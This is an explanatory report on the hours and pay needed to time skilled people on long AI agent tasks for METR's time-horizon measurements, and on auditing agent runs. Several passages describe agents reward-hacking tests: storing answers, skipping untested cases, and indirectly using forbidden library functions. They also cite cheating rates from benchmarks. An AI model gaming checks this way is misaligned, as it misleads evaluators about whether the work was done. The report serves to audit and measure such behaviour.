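# Human time and cost of baselining long agent tasks, and what they imply for auditing AI agent runs

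## What people are paid to do when AI agents are tested

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps with tools such as a command line or a web browser. Evaluators test agents by giving them tasks with a known goal and counting how often the agents reach it. An agent run is one attempt by an agent at one task. A program usually scores the run, for example by executing unit tests, which are small pieces of code that check whether other code gives the right output. The result is the run's automatic score.

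Evaluators pay people to do three separate jobs when they test AI agents. In baselining, a skilled person (a baseliner) attempts the same task as the agent under similar conditions. This timed attempt, called a human baseline, gives the task a length in human hours. In annotation, a person reads a task and its tests and judges whether they are fair, without doing the task. In an audit, a person examines a finished agent run and decides whether its automatic score can be trusted. The jobs are easy to confuse because one programmer could do all three, but they yield different information and their costs grow in different ways.

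### The task sets

Most published figures on baselining come from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) combines 170 tasks from three sets.

HCAST, short for Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks, supplied 97 of the tasks. They cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and take people from one minute to 30 hours. Each consists of written instructions, starting files and code that scores the result from 0 to 1.

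RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine learning research. In one, the worker must repair a language model whose embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent words, have been scrambled. Baseliners get eight hours to score as high as they can, whereas on HCAST they aim for a fixed target.

SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) has 66 single-step tasks that take 1 to 30 seconds. A typical task is to choose which of four files most likely contains a password. METR wrote them because even the easiest HCAST tasks were too long to measure models as weak as GPT-2.

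SWE-bench Verified, which does not come from METR, has 500 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source software projects. For each issue, the agent must write a code change that passes the project's tests. Software developers screened the issues and tests for fairness before the benchmark's release. It may no longer be a good measure of the strongest models. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) reports that OpenAI argued in February 2026 that contamination (solutions leaking into training data) and badly designed tests now limit it. It remains useful here because people have checked both its tests and the work agents submit to it.

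### One task, three jobs

Kwa and colleagues describe, as one example, an eight-hour task called "cuda_backtesting". The worker gets a Python program for backtesting, which means simulating trades on past market data to see how they would have gone. The goal is to make the program 30 times faster by writing CUDA kernels, small programs that run on an Nvidia graphics chip, while keeping all of its original functions.

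A baseliner on an HCAST task like this one works in the same computing environment as the agents. METR records the baseliner's screen and audio so that reviewers can catch cheating, and it pays bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners. METR gets a completion time only if the program reaches the target. If the baseliner gives up after five hours, METR still pays for those hours.

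An annotator would read the instructions and scoring code to look for faults, and would not have to write a kernel. For example, they would check whether the instructions specify how closely the new results must match the old ones, since a graphics chip may round numbers differently. They would also check whether the tests would reject a sound solution because it stores its output in an unexpected format, and whether someone could reach the target by saving the answers in advance. METR finds faults like these in its own tasks. When METR (2026) revised its suite in January, it removed 15 tasks and altered 53 others, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring code had errors, or the task was easy to "reward-hack" (pass without doing the work).

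The audit starts once an agent has finished. If the scoring code reports a 34-fold speed-up, the auditor has to find out whether it is real, using the agent's final code and the transcript, which is the full record of its actions, outputs and any visible reasoning. The kernels may work, or the agent may have noticed that the tests always use the same market data and stored the results, or dropped a kind of trade that the tests never include. One RE-Bench task forbids certain functions of PyTorch, a machine learning library, and Kwa and colleagues note that models sometimes use these functions indirectly, in a way that no automatic check can catch. The score alone would not reveal this, though they judge that it made no meaningful difference to their results.

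None of these jobs can replace another. Knowing that a person needs eight hours for the CUDA task doesn't help anyone decide whether an agent cheated on a particular run. An annotator can close the loopholes they think of, but an agent may find others.

### Why a passing score needs a second look

Automatic scoring is popular for good reasons. As METR's *Research Update* (2025) points out, tests are reusable, run quickly and need no human reviewer. But the score is usually a stand-in for what evaluators care about, which is whether the agent did the job.

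To check whether code that passes automated tests is also ready to merge, meaning ready for the project to adopt as it stands, METR gave 18 real issues from two large open-source projects to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The agent's code passed the tests 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 of the submissions and found none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the core function wrong. Because only four of the reviewed submissions had passed and both projects have unusually strict standards, the result shows that code can pass the tests without being ready to merge, but gives little indication of how often this happens.

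In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs, or proposed code changes) without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

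Their reasons ranged from untidy style to code that failed to fix the issue. An auditor therefore needs to know beforehand what counts as a false pass, because the audit will overturn far more scores if poor style counts than if only broken code does. The rejection rate also reflects when and how the study was done. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the agents had no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments as a human developer would.

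Cheating is a different failing from sloppy work, and recent figures for it vary a lot. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from Gray Swan, a security start-up that measured how often agents reward-hack in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did so 4.1% of the time. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 had a cheating probability of 11% and Grok had one of 78%. Because the figures for Opus 5.5 differ almost threefold between the two benchmarks, an evaluator can't use either one to work out how many of a hundred CUDA runs to distrust, so someone has to look at the runs.

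Scores can also be too low. The maintainers in METR's study reviewed a small batch of changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found one issue where the tests had rejected valid work. This is reassuring, but people had already screened the benchmark's tests for this fault.

### Where human time enters the formula

METR times people mainly in order to calculate an agent's time horizon: the human task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues fit this curve to each agent's results:

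p(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p(success) is the predicted probability that the agent completes a task, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply this probability falls as tasks get longer. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, and the predicted probability is σ(0), or one half.

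The fit produces h and β but needs t as an input, which baselining supplies. METR sets t to the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so successes of 4 and 16 hours give a t of 8 hours, rather than the 10 hours an ordinary average would give. David Rein, a METR researcher, explained in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP that METR does this because some people take far longer than others, and it doesn't want the slowest to dominate the result. When METR has no usable timing for a task, it uses an estimated time instead.

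The formula gives o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, about a 22% chance of success on the CUDA task, which took baseliners 480 minutes. Kwa and colleagues put o3's 50% horizon, h, at about 110 minutes and found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A fivefold gap implies a β of about 0.86 with natural logarithms, because σ reaches 0.8 when its input is log 4, and log 4 divided by log 5 is 0.86. The input to σ for the CUDA task is then 0.86 × (log 110 − log 480), or about −1.27, which yields the 22%. If the baseliners had needed only 240 minutes, the same h and β would give 34%.

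Each agent's curve has only two fitted numbers, so its 50% and 80% horizons are not fully independent estimates (METR, 2026). If an agent improves on very long tasks, its 80% horizon can even fall, because the whole curve becomes less steep to fit the new successes.

Errors in the human times t change the horizons h proportionally, so if every human time in the suite were twice as long, every horizon would double. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with less certain human times. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between one person and another moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, the period over which horizons double, moved by less than 10% in every variation. Uncertain baselines therefore weaken the claim that a certain agent can handle eight-hour tasks much more than the claim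 that agents are improving at a certain pace.

An audit can change a recorded success to a failure, which lowers h if it happens often enough on long tasks, but it doesn't change t. Annotation is relevant to both t and the agent's score, since a confusing task can waste a baseliner's hours and distort the score.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is a predicted average across tasks, so an agent's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

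### Paying once and paying with every run

METR's first time-horizon study drew on 2,529 hours of human baselines. Once evaluators have a human time for a task, they can use it for every agent that attempts the task, so they don't have to repeat the baselining for each new model. Kwa and colleagues used one set of human times for 16 models. Annotation can be reused too, because whether a test is fair does not depend on which model takes it.

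Audits can't be reused in this way. A reviewer who has read one model's CUDA run knows little about the next model's run, and not everything about the same model's second attempt. METR now launches six runs per task for each model, about 1,000 runs in all. It uses language models, keyword searches and staff to pick out suspicious runs, rather than having people read every run. Several human reviewers then check the suspicious runs and decide on any changes to the scores.

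For a single task, the human hours add up to

B + A × r × m

where B is all the paid hours of baselining, A the hours per audit, r the number of runs audited per model, and m the number of models. Take some round figures, chosen only for the arithmetic: three baseline attempts of eight hours each, so B is 24, and one hour per audit, with all six runs audited. The first model costs 24 hours of baselining and six of auditing. By the fourth model the auditing has caught up, at 24 hours. By the fourteenth it stands at 84 hours, and the baselining is still at 24, or less than two hours per model. If the evaluator audits one run in six instead, 14 models need only 14 hours of auditing. The share of runs that people check can thus matter more to the budget than the length of any one audit.

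Human times measured once per task may need updating later. In its January revision, METR changed the human time for 26 existing tasks and added 73 new tasks. Testing stronger agents also requires longer tasks, which need human times of their own. METR warns on its time-horizon page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks listed there. METR's next update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), came out in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work.

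The cost of paying people for each run is harder to avoid when the work is open-ended. In one of the new tasks, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs themselves and considered none of them useful. A task like that has no automatic score to audit, so the evaluator has to pay a person to score every submission.

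## Recruiting, timing and paying people for multi-hour tasks

### Finding people who can do the work

The time a person takes on a task means little unless they had a fair chance of finishing it. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to Kwa and colleagues, these professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR could instead time people picked at random off the street, as David Rein remarked in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, but most of them would never do this kind of work.

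METR doesn't insist on credentials, though. Its job advert from around January 2025, *Contractor Software Engineers*, was open to anyone who did well enough on a sample task. METR paid applicants for the sample, which it expected to take between 15 minutes and eight hours. It wanted at least 16 hours of baselining from each recruit by the end of the month. If the sample took eight hours, an evaluator could pay for 24 hours of someone's work and get 16 hours of baselines.

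METR matches people to tasks by hand. Rein said that this sometimes goes wrong because a baseliner with the right general background may never have used the one tool that a task depends on. Matching gets harder as tasks become more specialised. Mercor, a company that recruits people to train and test AI models, has also advertised for baseliners. Its advert, *Human Baseliner for Open-Ended ML Research Tasks*, requires at least three years in machine learning and practical expertise in at least one specialism, such as training language models from scratch or reinforcement learning. A person who is strong in one specialism may be weak in another, so a varied set of tasks needs several pools of people.

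In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's results rest on an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of its researchers' peers. The baseliners are certainly atypical. Kwa and colleagues themselves think they are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make the measured times too short.

Errors in the baseline times can change the doubling time only if they are uneven across tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger baseliners had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, the long tasks would look too short relative to the easy ones, and the doubling time could be wrong. Evaluators have a good reason to assign people this way, since a weak baseliner given a hard task usually produces no completion time.

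### Working under the agent's conditions

HCAST baseliners work in the same environment as the agents, an open-source platform called Vivaria that supplies a GPU if the task needs one. Baseliners can take breaks whenever they like, and the clock runs only while they work. They can search the web but can't use language models.

METR bans language models because it wants to know how long the task takes a person. The screen and audio recordings let METR enforce the ban, and Kwa and colleagues threw out attempts in which people had used AI tools against the rules. An evaluator should therefore expect to pay for some hours of work that produce no usable timing data.

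Mercor's baseliners also record their screens, but they can use AI coding assistants such as Cursor and Claude Code. This is closer to how many programmers now work, but the human result then depends on the assistant. It goes out of date when a better assistant comes out, whereas a time measured without AI can be compared with agents for years.

Mercor also limits each contractor to one attempt per task, because on a second attempt the person would already know much of the solution. Five attempts at a task therefore require five qualified people, who can be hard to find in a rare specialism.

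### When the clock stops

METR pays HCAST baseliners for up to eight hours per task. Some tasks take people longer than that, so the limit affects the measured times.

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* says the eight-hour limit is usually a cut-off, and illustrates the problem with two imaginary tasks. One takes people between 1 and 10 hours and the other between 1 and 100, with every time in each range equally likely. Among the people who finish within eight hours, the times for both tasks are spread evenly between 1 and 8 hours, so both tasks get a geometric mean of about 4 hours. Without the limit, the geometric mean would be just under 5 hours for the first task and more than 38 for the second. With the limit, only the share of people who finish distinguishes the two tasks, at 78% for the first and 7% for the second.

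RE-Bench avoids this problem by giving everyone the same eight hours, so every task counts as an eight-hour task. METR drew on the same pool of baseliners as for HCAST and offered the same kind of incentives. An agent succeeds at a task if it reaches the average score of the people who spent between seven and nine hours on that task. Fixing the time makes the budget easy to predict, and even a mediocre attempt supplies a useful score. But RE-Bench baseliners could use AI tools, and Kwa and colleagues warn that this may have raised their scores, which would also have raised the score an agent needs to succeed.

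SWAA needed a different method because its tasks take seconds. METR's usual set-up adds a few seconds to tens of seconds to each measurement, which hardly matters for an eight-hour task but is longer than a two-second task itself. METR built a web app and timed its own staff, starting the clock after they had read the general instructions and stopping it when they chose an answer. Staff made four attempts at each multiple-choice task and three at each fill-in-the-blank task. METR started with 71 tasks and dropped the five that more than one person had failed.

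### How many hours it took

The 2,529 hours in Kwa and colleagues' study cover 807 baselines, 558 from HCAST and RE-Bench and 249 from SWAA. Even at 30 seconds each, the SWAA attempts would total only about two hours, so the other 558 averaged about 4.5 hours each. The average for HCAST alone must be somewhat lower, since the RE-Bench attempts were meant to last eight hours.

The published counts don't match exactly. Kwa and colleagues report 286 successful baselines for HCAST and RE-Bench together, but elsewhere they report 286 for HCAST alone, out of about 460 attempts. They also give the number of tasks as both 170 and 169. Subtracting 460 from the combined total of 558 attempts leaves 98, but that may not be the number of RE-Bench attempts, because the two totals may reflect different exclusions. The discrepancy is tolerable for budgeting, because even if the 460 attempts accounted for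 all the hours, they would average only 5.5 hours each.

Kwa and colleagues' baseline figures leave out the attempts METR used to make sure that every task was possible. Someone completed each task at least once for this check, and many of these people were staff or worked under looser conditions. Anyone copying the procedure would need to pay for similar trial runs.

### What the hours cost

In its 2025 advert, METR offered $100 an hour, possibly more for very skilled people, plus two bonuses based on the average number of hours baseliners took on the task. Anyone who completed the task received $50 times that average. The fastest person received another $100 times the average, although on tasks with a continuous score this second bonus went to the highest scorer. If nobody succeeded, the baseliners split the second bonus equally.

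Suppose three people complete a task in four, six and eight hours. The average is six hours, so each gets a $300 success bonus, and the fastest gets another $600. The fastest earns $1,300 for four hours of work and the slowest earns $1,100 for eight, so people have a reason to hurry even though METR pays by the hour. METR pays $3,300 in total for 18 hours of work, or about $183 an hour.

More generally, the cost in dollars per hour of baselining is

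100 + 50s + 100/n

where n is the number of people who attempt the task and s is the share who succeed. This assumes that the average counts every attempt, including failures. If five people attempt a task and half of such attempts succeed, as happened on METR's longer tasks, the cost is $145 an hour. If one person attempts it and succeeds, the cost is $250 an hour. The base rate alone is a poor guide to the bill.

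METR's actual spending is less clear. In a comment under *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a co-author of the time-horizon paper wrote that METR had spent over $150,000 on baselining, excluding the bounty it paid to task contributors and the infrastructure for baselining. On the podcast, Rein gave a looser estimate of between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars for the HCAST baselines, not counting RE-Bench, which was a separate project.

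Dividing $150,000 by 2,529 hours gives roughly $59 an hour, or about $270 for each of the 558 longer attempts. But "over $150,000" is a minimum, and the comment doesn't specify which attempts the money paid for. If some of it went on HCAST tasks that the paper didn't use, or on attempts that METR later discarded, the hours in the paper cost less than $59 each. They cost more if the sum leaves out RE-Bench.

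METR said in the advert that it had recently raised the rate, so it presumably paid less than $100 an hour for many of the earlier hours. The 2,529 hours would have cost about $253,000 at the advertised base rate, before any bonuses, and about $367,000 at $145 an hour.

An evaluator planning new baselines should therefore start from the advertised terms. A budget based on $59 an hour would cover only about 40% of the cost at $145. Kwa and colleagues assumed $143.61 an hour, based on a Google engineer's salary, when they compared the cost of agents with the cost of people. METR assumed $150 an hour in a later comparison, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Neither figure is a record of actual pay, but both suggest that $145 is a sensible planning figure for skilled engineers. At that rate, one eight-hour attempt costs $1,160 and five cost $5,800.

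Five attempts at a 40-hour task would cost $29,000, and five at a task that takes a working month, which Kwa and colleagues put at 167 hours, would cost about $121,000. The latter is four-fifths of the $150,000 that METR's author mentioned for the whole baselining effort. These estimates are probably too low because they use the same hourly rate and success rate as before. Rein noted that longer tasks require more specialised people, who charge more, and that people fail them more often.

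These costs influence which tasks METR creates. A single mistake has severe consequences in very few of its tasks, and Kwa and colleagues explain that this was partly to limit the expected cost of baselining. If one wrong command in the seventh hour could ruin an attempt, METR would often pay for seven hours of work without getting a completion time. Rein said that creating the tasks was still more expensive and difficult than timing people on them.

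### How baseliners spend their time

METR staff watched recordings of 50 baselines to see how people spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit their answer. A ten-minute baseline might therefore include only two and a half minutes of work on the problem itself.

Reading time matters much less for multi-hour tasks, as long as their instructions aren't much longer. Seven and a half minutes of reading is three-quarters of a ten-minute task but less than 2% of an eight-hour one. Counting reading time makes short tasks look longer than they are, which overstates the ability of weak models that can manage only short tasks.

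Baseliners also spent more than 25% of their time reminding themselves of things they needed to know, such as how to set up port forwarding (redirecting network traffic from one port to another). Unlike the time spent on instructions, this time may well grow with the length of the task. If the same share applied to an eight-hour attempt, it would take more than two hours, or about $290 at the planning rate. METR lists having less to look up as one reason agents finish tasks faster than people.

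Fifty recordings are too few to estimate precise shares for each kind of task. The review still gives evaluators an easy way to improve their baselines by letting people practise submitting an answer before the clock starts.

### Outside contractors against maintainers

HCAST tasks are designed to need little context, meaning the knowledge of a codebase or organisation that regular workers have and outsiders lack. To see how people and agents fare when context matters more, Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues from one of METR's internal code repositories. METR's staff had to fix these issues anyway, and none of the models could have seen the solutions in training. One issue contained two unrelated pieces of work, so the researchers split it, making six tasks in total.

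Kwa and colleagues recorded how long the repository's maintainers took and had outside contractors attempt the same work. Maintainers then scored the results by hand, as they would when reviewing any proposed change. A score of 1 meant the work could be merged as it stood, 0.75 meant it had only trivial faults, 0.25 meant it needed small changes before merging, and 0 meant it needed a fundamental rewrite. The table gives all six maintainer times and all four contractor times from the paper.

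| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | Ratio | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 16.2 | 76 min |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 5.7 | 93 min |
| Issue 9, part 1 | 235 min | – | – | – | – |
| Issue 9, part 2 | 5 min | 69 min | 1 | 13.8 | 64 min |
| Issue 10 | 20 min | – | – | – | – |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 18.6 | 88 min |

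The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. Issue 1 was a plotting script that crashed because it couldn't find a file. A maintainer fixed it in 5 minutes and a contractor in 81. Issue 11 only required adding simple comments to ten Python files, but it took a contractor more than an hour and a half. Issue 8, which concerned a statistical method called bootstrapping, has the smallest ratio in the table. Even that ratio understates the gap, because the contractor's work still needed changes after 113 minutes.

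Much of the delay came from contractors having to find out what unfamiliar tools were, such as DVC (which manages data and the steps that process it), or remind themselves how methods such as bootstrapping work. The maintainers used these tools and methods regularly.

The contractors needed between 64 and 93 extra minutes on every task, whether the maintainer had taken 5 minutes or 20 (last column of the table). We would expect this if finding their way around the repository took them about 80 minutes regardless of the task. In that case, the ratios may overstate how much slower outsiders would be on longer tasks. A job that takes a maintainer eight hours would take a contractor a little over nine, compared with 40 if the contractor took five times as long.

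Four attempts are too few to show which is right, especially as one was on a slightly different version of the task. The only issue that took a maintainer several hours has no contractor time. A larger job might also require the contractor to learn more of the codebase.

Kwa and colleagues found a little more evidence when they timed baseliners on six issues from SWE-bench Verified. Developers had estimated that four of the issues would take under 15 minutes for an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. The baseliners took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The developers had put the other two at one to four hours, and the baseliners took between two and three hours on each. These results fit the idea that missing context mainly inflates times on short tasks.

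### Choosing whom to hire

On cost alone, maintainers are a much better choice than contractors. On the four tasks with times for both, the maintainers needed 35 minutes in total and the contractors needed 356. At $100 an hour, the contractor's time on Issue 1 was worth $135, and a maintainer paid $1,600 an hour would still have cost less.

But the contractors' times predicted agents' performance better. Kwa and colleagues ran three models from 2024 on all six tasks. One was OpenAI's o1, which had a 50% time horizon of about 39 minutes. Its average score was 0.43 on the four tasks that had both a maintainer's and a contractor's time. The time-horizon formula, with the same slope as in the CUDA example, predicts an average success rate of 80% using the maintainers' times and 33% using the contractors' times. A score isn't quite the same as a success rate, and four tasks are very few, but 33%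 is clearly closer to o1's result.

The difference is clearest for issue 11, where the maintainer's time was five minutes and the contractor's was 93. The models never completed it in about 30 runs, so the contractor's time was a much better guide to how hard it was for them.

Like an outside contractor, an agent starts with no experience of the project. However, Kwa and colleagues observed that the models were familiar with the tools that had puzzled the contractors, but struggled with the wider context of a real codebase. Contractor times may therefore become a worse guide as agents get better at exploring unfamiliar code.

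Evaluators have little choice but to hire outsiders for tasks like those in HCAST, because a newly written task has no maintainers apart from its author. This is reasonable as long as readers know what the resulting times mean. METR recommends thinking of its two-hour tasks as work that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. It says its times probably overestimate how long an expert would need, because professionals doing similar work in their own jobs have much more context.

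For tasks from an existing codebase, an evaluator could pay contractors to explore the code before the clock starts. If this takes about 80 minutes per codebase, it would add about $190 per person at the planning rate, and each person could then attempt several tasks in the same codebase. Their times would be closer to a maintainer's, but would probably predict less well whether an agent that starts without preparation would succeed.

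A company deciding whether to give work to an agent needs the maintainers' times, because its own staff would otherwise do the job. On Issue 1, a successful agent would save a maintainer five minutes, minus any time the maintainer spent checking its work. If the company used the contractor's time instead, it would put the saving at 81 minutes.

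## Failed and abandoned attempts

### How often people fail

Skilled people often fail METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues count 286 successes in about 460 attempts on HCAST, a baseline success rate of 62%. If those successes include RE-Bench runs, the rate is 51% of 558 attempts.

Success becomes much less likely as tasks get longer. On SWAA, where tasks take seconds, METR's staff succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts, or 95%. That figure was probably raised by dropping tasks that more than one person had failed. On the longer HCAST tasks, the success rate was often below 50%. Evaluators baselining eight-hour tasks should therefore plan for half or fewer of the attempts to succeed.

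A more recent project, *Think Fast* (2026), had a similar overall success rate. It estimates time horizons for models that must answer without first writing out their reasoning. Its researchers recruited people through their professional networks to attempt problems from 12 families of benchmarks, and 495 of the 733 attempts (67.5%) succeeded. Like METR, they took human times only from the successful attempts.

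### Why people fail

Kwa and colleagues attribute many of the failures to causes that have little to do with the task. Some baseliners lacked the expertise they needed. Others gave up for no clear reason, perhaps because something interrupted them or they got bored. METR's mix of hourly pay and bonuses also encouraged people to make a quick guess or give up early, because they could expect to earn more on another task.

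The bonuses in METR's 2025 advert show how this could happen. Suppose a baseliner is two hours into a task that takes people eight hours on average, and thinks that six more hours would give them a 10% chance of success. The success bonus is $50 times the average, or $400, so staying is worth $40 in expected bonus, or about $7 an hour. Switching to a four-hour task with an 80% chance of success is worth $160, or $40 an hour. Since the base pay rate is the same for both, they would expect to earn more by leaving. METR accepted this because it was trying to collect as many successes as possible.

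Nobody has published separate counts of the baseliners who gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time. Kwa and colleagues report only totals, as does the summary of baselines in *Think Fast*.

This gap affects the budget, because at METR's base rate someone who gives up after half an hour costs $50, while someone who works until the eight-hour limit costs $800. Running out of time also shows that the person needs more than eight hours for the task, whereas quitting after half an hour shows very little about it.

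### What a success costs

A buyer who wants a completion time has to pay for the failures along the way. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, there are on average (1 − p)/p failures for every success, which means one failure at p = 0.5 and three at p = 0.25. Let S be the average length of a successful attempt and F the average length of a failed one. The hours per success are then

S + F(1 − p)/p

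If successful attempts at a task last eight hours and half of all attempts succeed, each success comes with one failure on average. If the people who fail give up after two hours, each success takes 10 paid hours, which cost the buyer $1,450 at the planning rate of $145 an hour. If they work the full eight hours, each success takes 16 paid hours and costs $2,320.

The table repeats this calculation for other success rates. The cost depends heavily on how long people persist before failing, especially when few succeed.

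| Success rate | Hours per success if failures stop at 2 hours | Cost | Hours per success if failures last 8 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 9.2 | $1,340 | 12.9 | $1,870 |
| 50% | 10 | $1,450 | 16 | $2,320 |
| 30% | 12.7 | $1,840 | 26.7 | $3,870 |

METR paid for about 2,527 hours across 558 HCAST and RE-Bench attempts. If those attempts produced 286 successes, it paid for nearly nine hours per success, about twice the length of the average attempt. If all 286 successes came from HCAST, and 98 of the attempts were eight-hour RE-Bench attempts, HCAST took about six hours per success. Both estimates include tasks that take minutes as well as tasks that take all day, so they are too low for a set of only long tasks.

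An evaluator may also pay for several attempts and get no completion time. With a 50% success rate, five attempts all fail about 3% of the time. With a 30% success rate, five attempts all fail 17% of the time, and three attempts all fail 34% of the time. The evaluator must then use an estimated time, as METR did for 21 HCAST tasks.

These figures assume that each person's chance of failing is independent of whether others failed. If a task depends on a tool that few people know, the second and third baseliners may well fail for the same reason as the first. Paying for more attempts by similar people would then help less than the formula suggests.

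### Why counting only successes makes tasks look short

Kwa and colleagues explain that to use failed attempts properly they would have to estimate how the chance of success rises with time spent on each task, which would require many more baselines. They also wanted to leave out failures whose causes don't apply to AI models.

The second reason is only partly convincing, because models give up too. METR's researchers sorted samples of failed agent runs by cause and attributed 8 of 31 failures by GPT-4 and 16 of 32 by o1 to "premature task abandonment". But agents don't quit to take a better-paid task, so METR has a stronger case for ignoring human failures caused by its pay scheme.

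Leaving out failures shortens the measured times because slow people are more likely to fail. With an eight-hour limit, anyone who would have finished in the ninth hour counts as a failure, and the average excludes their time. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives a hypothetical example in which a task that takes up to 100 hours is measured at about four hours for this reason. METR also let baseliners drop tasks on which they were making no progress, which would remove some slow attempts long before the limit.

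Luck can also make a task look shorter than it is. If a bug has two plausible causes and no evidence favours either, people who investigate the right one first might finish in three hours, while people who investigate the wrong one run out of time. The measured time is then three hours, even if half the baseliners failed. If an agent makes the wrong choice, METR records a failure on what looks like a three-hour task, which makes the agent's time horizon too short.

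Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and say it would be serious for some tasks, such as those that require guessing. They expect it to be largest on long tasks, since people fail those most often. If long tasks take people even longer than METR estimates, the newest models are further ahead of the old ones than its figures show, and progress has been faster.

### Counting a failure as "longer than X"

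Medical researchers have a similar problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They know only that those patients survived past the end of the trial. Survival analysis is a set of methods for using this partial information. In baselining, an attempt that fails after X hours would count as evidence that the task takes that person longer than X.

Suppose five people attempt a task. One gives up after two hours, one succeeds after four, another succeeds after six, and two are still working when they reach the eight-hour limit. METR's method uses only the two successful times, which have a geometric mean of 4.9 hours.

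Survival analysis goes through the attempts in order of duration. At four hours, four people are still working and one of them finishes, so the estimated share of people who need longer than four hours is three-quarters. At six hours, one of the remaining three finishes, so the estimated share who need longer than six hours is two-thirds of three-quarters, or one half. The estimated median is therefore about six hours, 22% longer than METR's method gives.

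The person who gave up after two hours does not affect this result, because they left before anyone had finished. This partly addresses METR's concern about boredom and interruptions. A wrong guess after ten minutes would count only as evidence that the task takes longer than ten minutes, which is true of nearly all these tasks.

But the method assumes that the people who stopped would have finished at the same rate as those who kept working. That is reasonable if they stopped because of a phone call. If they stopped because they were stuck, they would probably have needed longer than the others, so even the corrected time is too short. If they lacked the right expertise, they might never have finished, in which case the failure reflects a mistake in matching people to tasks.

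Survival analysis also can't show much about what happens after the time limit. On the imaginary task that takes between 1 and 100 hours, 93% of people are still working at eight hours. An evaluator could conclude that the median is more than eight hours, which is much better than a measured time of four. To estimate whether it is 20 hours or 50, they would have to assume a shape for the rest of the distribution. A log-normal distribution would be a natural choice, because Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithms of baseline times roughly follow a bell curve. But with so few people finishing, the estimate would depend heavily on that assumption.

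METR agreed in January 2026 that survival analysis would lengthen its task time estimates, but it still left out failed attempts because baseliners had often failed for irrelevant reasons.

### How much difference the failures make

When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account in the November 2026 reanalysis, time horizons rose by 28–47%. An increase of that size would raise o3's horizon from 110 minutes to between 141 and 162. This correction is substantial but much smaller than the factor of 2.3 for a systematic error in the human times. Including the uncertainty in human times also widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.

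The doubling time still changed by less than 10%. Even if the oldest model's horizon had risen by 28% and the newest one's by 47%, the ratio between them would have grown by 15%, or a fifth of a doubling. Over a period with ten doublings, that would change the doubling time by about 2%.

This is less reassuring for very long tasks, because failed attempts can be used to correct a task's human time only if people have attempted the task. In its January revision, METR had measured human times for 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

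The baseliners' own time horizon also indicates how much the failures matter. Kwa and colleagues calculated it by fitting the same kind of curve to people's results as to AI models' results. Because METR paid people for up to eight hours per task, Kwa and colleagues expected a 50% horizon of around eight hours, but it was about 1.5 hours. Taken literally, this would mean that o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, had already overtaken skilled professionals.

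Kwa and colleagues consider the figure artificially low because so many failures seemed to result from the pay scheme, and they warn against comparing it directly with a model's time horizon.

Counting only successes probably lowers the human horizon too. The hypothetical task that takes up to 100 hours would be recorded as a four-hour task that only 7% of people could do. A few tasks like that would make people look unreliable at four-hour work, when the tasks are actually much longer.

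### Whether people should be the yardstick

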